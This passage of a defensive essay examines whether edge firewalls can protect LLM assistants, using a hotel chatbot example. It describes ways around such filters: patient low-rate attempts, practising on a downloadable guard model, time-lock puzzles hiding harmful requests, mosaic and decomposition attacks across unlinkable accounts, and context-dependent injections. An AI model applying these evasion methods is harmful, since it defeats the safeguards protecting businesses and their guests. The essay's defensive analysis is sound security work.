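Because persistence helps an attacker so much, a defender can try to slow the attempts down. With a rate limit of 20 messages a day, the 100 attempts in the worked example take five days instead of an hour or two. The patient attacker who sends two or three messages a day needs about 40 days and never reaches the limit. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) mentions the same weakness in bot detection, where slow campaigns stay below the thresholds.

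Cloudflare also counts tokens in AI requests and replies, and customers can set limits based on that count. These limits restrain people who send enormous prompts, which are expensive to process, but do little against a series of one-line attempts.

If the hotel bans an account after its fifth blocked prompt, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of getting one through before the ban. With 20 accounts, he gets 100 attempts and his chance is back at 87%. A ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. It works well if each account requires a verified payment card and badly if an email address is enough. The hotel's booking assistant doesn't require an account, so the hotel could only ban internet addresses or browser fingerprints, which attackers can change and innocent guests may share.

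Bans also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose a regular user sends 200 harmless messages a month. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the filter has a 5% chance of flagging at least five of them, which would cause the user to lose the account. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 2 in a million. A firewall needs a very low false positive rate before anyone connects it to an automatic ban.

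None of these measures counts attempts made elsewhere. Cloudflare's unsafe-topics module uses Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and send the hotel only the messages that passed. Some of those would still be blocked because Cloudflare's set-up differs from the copy. A detector that nobody outside the company can run is harder to practise on, though attackers may still learn something from a similar one.

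The firewall can also reveal less to attackers. Fastly says that attackers change their method once they notice a block, so it disguises its blocks of login attempts that use stolen passwords. A fake "wrong password" message is convincing because most stolen passwords are wrong. A chat assistant has no reply that works as well. If the hotel's assistant answers an injection with a bland sentence about check-in times, the attacker still learns that the injection failed, but not whether the filter or the model stopped it, so he knows less when he plans the next attempt. A guest whose harmless message is blocked by mistake will get the same sentence and think the assistant is useless.

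Fast updates shorten the time a working attack stays useful. Cloudflare traditionally committed to having a rule live within 12 hours of the first demonstration of a new attack, but it now considers that too slow. An attacker who tries once a minute can make 720 attempts in 12 hours. A finished rule reaches Cloudflare's whole network in less than 30 seconds. For React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular tool for building websites, the company had a rule in place hours before the official advisory.

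Walter makes a similar case for Akamai's automated rule-writing for web attacks. The system proposes new detections, checks them against live traffic and passes the best ones to experts for review. Walter says testing showed "zero false-positive impact", but the article doesn't explain how Akamai measured this.

With prompts, most of the delay may come before anyone starts writing a rule. Researchers announce flaws in popular software, so everyone who runs it can check whether they are affected, but nobody announces a prompt that works against the hotel's assistant. The prompt passed the filter without raising an alarm, so if staff read a sample of the logs once a week, the attacker may have a week before the 12 hours begin. A new rule will then stop exact copies and close variants, but stopping a paraphrase may require new training data, and retraining the classifier can shift the scores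 that customers' thresholds depend on.

Updates help a lot once a working prompt becomes public. Rate limits and bans don't help then, because a thousand people each need only one attempt. A rule that catches the published wording stops most of them, since few people who copy a prompt from a forum rewrite it.

Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* takes this idea further in defending against bots. Cloudflare concedes that "a determined attack always finds a way through" and aims to make adapting more expensive. According to SiliconANGLE, the system writes narrow, short-lived rules and replaces them so often that what an attacker learns by probing a site is already out of date.

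Rotation would have a drawback for prompts, because an attacker can resend a blocked message. If the firewall picks one of two detectors at random, a message that only the first one catches gets through half the time, so an attacker who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Running both detectors on every message would stop it each time, but would take more computing and cause more false alarms. Rotation is more useful when a new rule replaces one that attackers have already learned to avoid, as long as the old gap doesn't reopen.

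## Whether a filter outside the model can be enough

Adaptive tests show that particular filters fail, but a better filter might still succeed. There are four arguments that no filter outside the model can be enough, however well it is built. A filter would be enough if the hotel could give its assistant access to refunds, bookings and email, and rely on the filter alone to prevent abuse.

### A filter cheaper than the model

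An edge filter has to use much less computation than the model, or every answer would cost far more and arrive later. If working out what a prompt means takes more computation than the filter has time for, the filter has to classify the prompt without its meaning, while the model can still work out the meaning and act on it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this idea in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any program that generates a wide variety of harmless prompts, there are a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

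The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to set but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two primes. With *n* = 77, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, but decades of experience support the assumption.

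In the proof, the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The puzzle replaces the random choices used to write a harmless prompt, so the finished prompt looks like any other.

One objection is that no hotel would use such a model, because it has a special mode that looks for puzzles in ordinary sentences and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this may be "contrived". In the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outsider's filter should work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a fair reply to a vendor who promises protection for any model, but the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that works for the model the hotel uses, which is all the hotel needs.

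The assumption that the filter is much faster than the model is closer to reality. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. However, the theorem requires a very large gap in speed. If the model can take *t* steps, the result covers filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model could take a million steps, the result would cover filters that take fewer than about a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a filter must fail if it takes a fiftieth as many steps as the model. Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments in which many jailbreaks got past two guard models, but these are weak evidence for that claim because one guard was larger than two of the three models it protected.

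The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover filters on replies. Such a filter could catch the result, because the model answers the concealed request much as it would answer an open one. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about replies, which holds even for filters that use more computing than the model. It assumes that harm depends on a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as the long-term effects of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that a reply filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, which is true of a card number in a reply.

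Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, reach a related limit without cryptography. They prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for some rules about meaning or effect, such as a ban on programs that do a certain thing when run. Every filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes, but these could still be rare among the infinitely many possible texts. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate.

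Both results rule out a general guarantee but don't predict how often a real filter fails. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore slightly overstates Ball and colleagues' theorems, which show that holes exist for some models.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) likewise argues that outside guards miss useful signals inside the model, and that an attack has already succeeded by the time a filter checks the reply. The second claim is true if the assistant has already issued a refund, but an attacker who only wants a phone number hasn't succeeded until he receives it. A check like Anthropic's probe narrows the gap in computing power, but it can't run at the edge.

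### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose the hotel's assistant must never reveal whether a singer is staying there, and a fan wants to find out. He asks whether the largest suite is free on 4 June, whether the pool is open that evening, and whether the side entrance is available for a delivery. The assistant replies that the suite is taken, the pool is closed for a private booking, and the side entrance is reserved. Any guest might ask these questions, and the hotel wants the assistant to answer them. But the singer has a concert in town that night, so the fan can reasonably guess that the singer is staying at the hotel.

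Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call such a series "mosaic prompts". They argue that forbidden information can consist of permitted parts and a way of combining them, and that a user can ask for the parts in separate conversations. If the filter judges each conversation separately, it can apply its rule correctly every time and still fail to protect the information.

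Even a filter that allows only two different replies lets a user extract information one yes-or-no answer at a time. An eleven-digit phone number has 100 billion possible values, so 37 answers are enough to identify it. This works only if the assistant has the number and the filter allows the questions.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user must know how to combine the parts. Someone who builds a forbidden text from single letters must already have the text. Splitting a task can also make it harder. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a strong model solved 44% of twelve tasks when it received them directly. The success rate fell to 28% when a weaker model split the tasks according to a fixed plan and passed on the parts, but rose to 64% when the weaker model adjusted its plan after each answer. The weaker model solved none of the tasks alone.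 These figures measure task success, not whether the method gets past a monitor.

A harmful task can be split into parts that each look harmless to a filter, even if the whole task doesn't. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a language model to split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each, and three guard models to check that each part looked harmless on its own.

The filter could keep the history of each session. If the fan asks all three questions in one chat, a monitor could detect that they concern the same evening and the same kind of guest. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reports that earlier monitors did well when they could observe the whole history in which the user collected the answers. The paper studies the case where they can't, because the requests come from accounts that nobody can link.

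The fan could ask one question from his phone and another from his laptop, and have a friend ask the third. To catch him, the hotel would have to compare conversations with each other. With 10,000 conversations a day, there are about 50 million pairs, so a monitor that wrongly linked one pair in a million would raise about 50 false alarms a day. Linking all three questions would mean comparing groups of three conversations, and there are far more of those than pairs. The questions alone also wouldn't show whether they came from one fan or from three families planning their holidays.

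Timing is also difficult. The fan's first question gives no reason for suspicion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore gives a monitor no credit for stopping a harmful series too early. The monitor must flag the series after the evidence appears but before the harm is done. In the hotel's case, this may leave only the moment before the third answer.

Checking session history stops the simplest version of the attack, and the hotel could do this where accounts are hard to open. The argument still holds for secrets that can be inferred from a few innocent facts, since the filter may never have all the facts together. The argument matters less for a guest's phone number, because the hotel can prevent the assistant from accessing it.

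### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. If the hotel's website looks up bookings by surname and pastes whatever the guest types into a database command, a guest can type text that changes what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command.

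In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train the model to prioritise certain instructions, mark untrusted text, or try to detect attacks, but he regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf.

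OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the company finds firm guarantees "challenging" but expects fast countermeasures to reduce the risk considerably over time.

But the argument is about the model, and a filter is a separate program. A small classifier that only outputs a score can't send an email, whatever the text tells it. It can make mistakes, but the missing boundary inside the model doesn't make them inevitable and is, if anything, a reason to have a filter.

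A filter outside the model has a difficult task because it has to predict which sentences the model will treat as instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, and against products whose vendors claim they "stop" prompt injection instead of explaining how they reduce it.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave a filter at the edge with another difficulty, because chat messages are supposed to contain instructions. "Answer in Portuguese" and "list the cheapest rooms first" both tell the assistant what to do, and the hotel wants it to comply. The filter has to determine which instructions this user may give, which depends more on the hotel's rules than on the wording.

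Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that SQL injection mostly affects the database, while the damage from prompt injection depends on the permissions and tools of the whole application. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents and divided attacks into seven stages, from getting the text to the model to carrying out the attacker's goal. At least 15 attacks went through four or more stages (the abstract gives 21). Stages such as planting instructions in the assistant's memory or spreading to other systems happen behind the edge, so a defence that concentrates on the first message covers only the beginning of an attack.

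Parameterised queries protect a database from SQL injection whatever the input contains. The comparison shows that a filter can't give a language model this kind of protection, but it doesn't prove that filters must fail.

### The same words from two people

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses "AI firewalling", which places a classifier between an agent and the outside world. OpenAI writes that such systems usually don't catch fully developed attacks, because the classifier faces the same problem as someone trying to detect a lie, often "without necessary context". OpenAI names no products and gives no detection rates, so its claim about what firewalls usually catch is hard to check, though the reasoning behind it is easier to test.

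A detector that examines only a message's text must give identical messages the same score, even when one is legitimate and the other is an attack. For example, the hotel's assistant might receive the message "Please send the confirmation for Ana's booking to my new email address." The assistant should help if Ana wrote it, but the message is an attack if her former husband wrote it to find out where she is staying.

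Improving such a detector cannot help, because it will always flag the same share of Ana's requests as of her former husband's. Its detection rate therefore equals its false positive rate, and its precision equals the share of attacks among these messages. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false at any threshold.

An edge firewall can consider the sender's address, browser and bot score, and it could check a signed login token that identifies the user. If the token belongs to Ana, the request is probably genuine. But a token only proves who is asking. To decide whether that person may see the booking, the firewall would also need the hotel's booking records and its rules about who may act for a guest, such as a travel agent, assistant or parent. The hotel could copy all of this to the edge and keep it up to date, but its own server already has the records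 and can do the check. That check would be ordinary access control, which doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt.

OpenAI gives a similar example of a customer who claims that a refund never arrived. Only the payment records can show whether the claim is true.

The context argument is the most convincing of the four for an edge firewall, because it doesn't assume an unusual model or a clever attacker. It applies only to requests that are acceptable from some people but not others. The hotel doesn't want anyone to get help with a weapon or read the developer's instructions through the chat, so a filter can judge those requests without identifying the user.

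### What the firewall adds

A firewall may be worth having even if it can't be enough on its own. A large hotel chain might run twelve assistants on four different models. If a strike begins and the lawyers want no assistant to discuss it, one rule at the edge can cover all twelve. Otherwise, twelve teams would have to change their code or instructions, and one would probably finish late. According to Molteni, Cloudflare's firewall can work in front of models on Cloudflare's own platform or anyone else's, so the rule could stay in place when a team switches models.

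Quick updates help most once a working prompt becomes public, and they also give developers time to find a proper fix. Brodt and colleagues note that individual jailbreaks lose their effect as vendors update models and filters, although the underlying weakness remains.

The firewall also gives the security team logs in one place. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Edge logs record attempts that never reached the hotel's server, and the server's logs record failed tool calls. Together, they could reveal somebody who was blocked for a week and then began requesting odd amounts from the refund tool.

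The firewall's simplest benefit is that it removes crude attacks with little effort. Suppose the hotel receives 1,000 attacks a month, of which 900 were copied from forums and 100 were written specifically for this assistant. If the filter catches 95% of the copied attacks and 20% of the others, it stops 875 and lets 125 through. Staff have far fewer incidents to investigate, and the model doesn't have to process most of the attacks. However, 80 of the 125 attacks that get through were written specifically for this assistant. The hotel would learn very little about the attackers it has most reason to fear from a monthly report of 875 blocked attacks, however impressive that total looked.

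### Limits on what the assistant may do

The expected loss is roughly the number of attacks, times the chance that one passes the filter, times the chance that the assistant then obeys it, times the damage it does. A filter reduces the chance that an attack reaches the assistant. Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the damage an attack can do once the assistant obeys it, and this works the same way however sophisticated the attack is.

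| What the attacker wants | What a filter would have to recognise | A limit that works without recognising the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A refund to his own card for someone else's stay | A false story about a failed payment | The refund tool pays only the card used for the booking |
| Another guest's phone number | That he isn't that guest | The lookup tool returns only the logged-in guest's record |
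| The customer list, by email | An instruction hidden in a document | The email tool writes only to approved addresses |
| An offensive reply to post online | A request for insults, or the insult itself | None |

The limits in the table have to be ordinary code that runs outside the model. An instruction not to refund strangers is just more text in the model's input, and an attacker may get the model to make an exception.

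Amer and colleagues explain why such limits can be exact where filters can't. A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if it can check and stop every action before it happens, and if an algorithm can decide which series of actions break the rule. To enforce "No refund above €100", the monitor only has to compare two numbers, without judging whether the guest's story is true.

A rule can be perfectly enforced and still be inadequate. If the hotel caps each refund at €100 but not the total, an attacker who gets 50 refunds still takes €5,000. Somebody has to work out in advance the worst the assistant could do, and David C suggests assuming the attacker has direct access to its tools. He thinks a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the hotel can't accept the remaining risk.

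The limits can also change during a task. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the hotel's assistant would lose access to guest records while it processed a stranger's review. The rule helps even with injections that never pass through the edge.

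OpenAI looks for dangerous combinations in a similar way. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to an outside site. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url is also a detector and can make mistakes, but it only has to recognise information leaving the conversation, not the many ways of persuading a model to send it.

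Limits make the assistant less useful. A guest whose card has expired since she booked would have to call the front desk for her refund, and staff who must approve fifty requests a day may soon approve them without reading them. Limits also don't help when the text itself is harmful. An assistant without any tools can still insult a guest or give dangerous medical advice, and the hotel then depends on the model's refusal training and on filters that check the assistant's replies.
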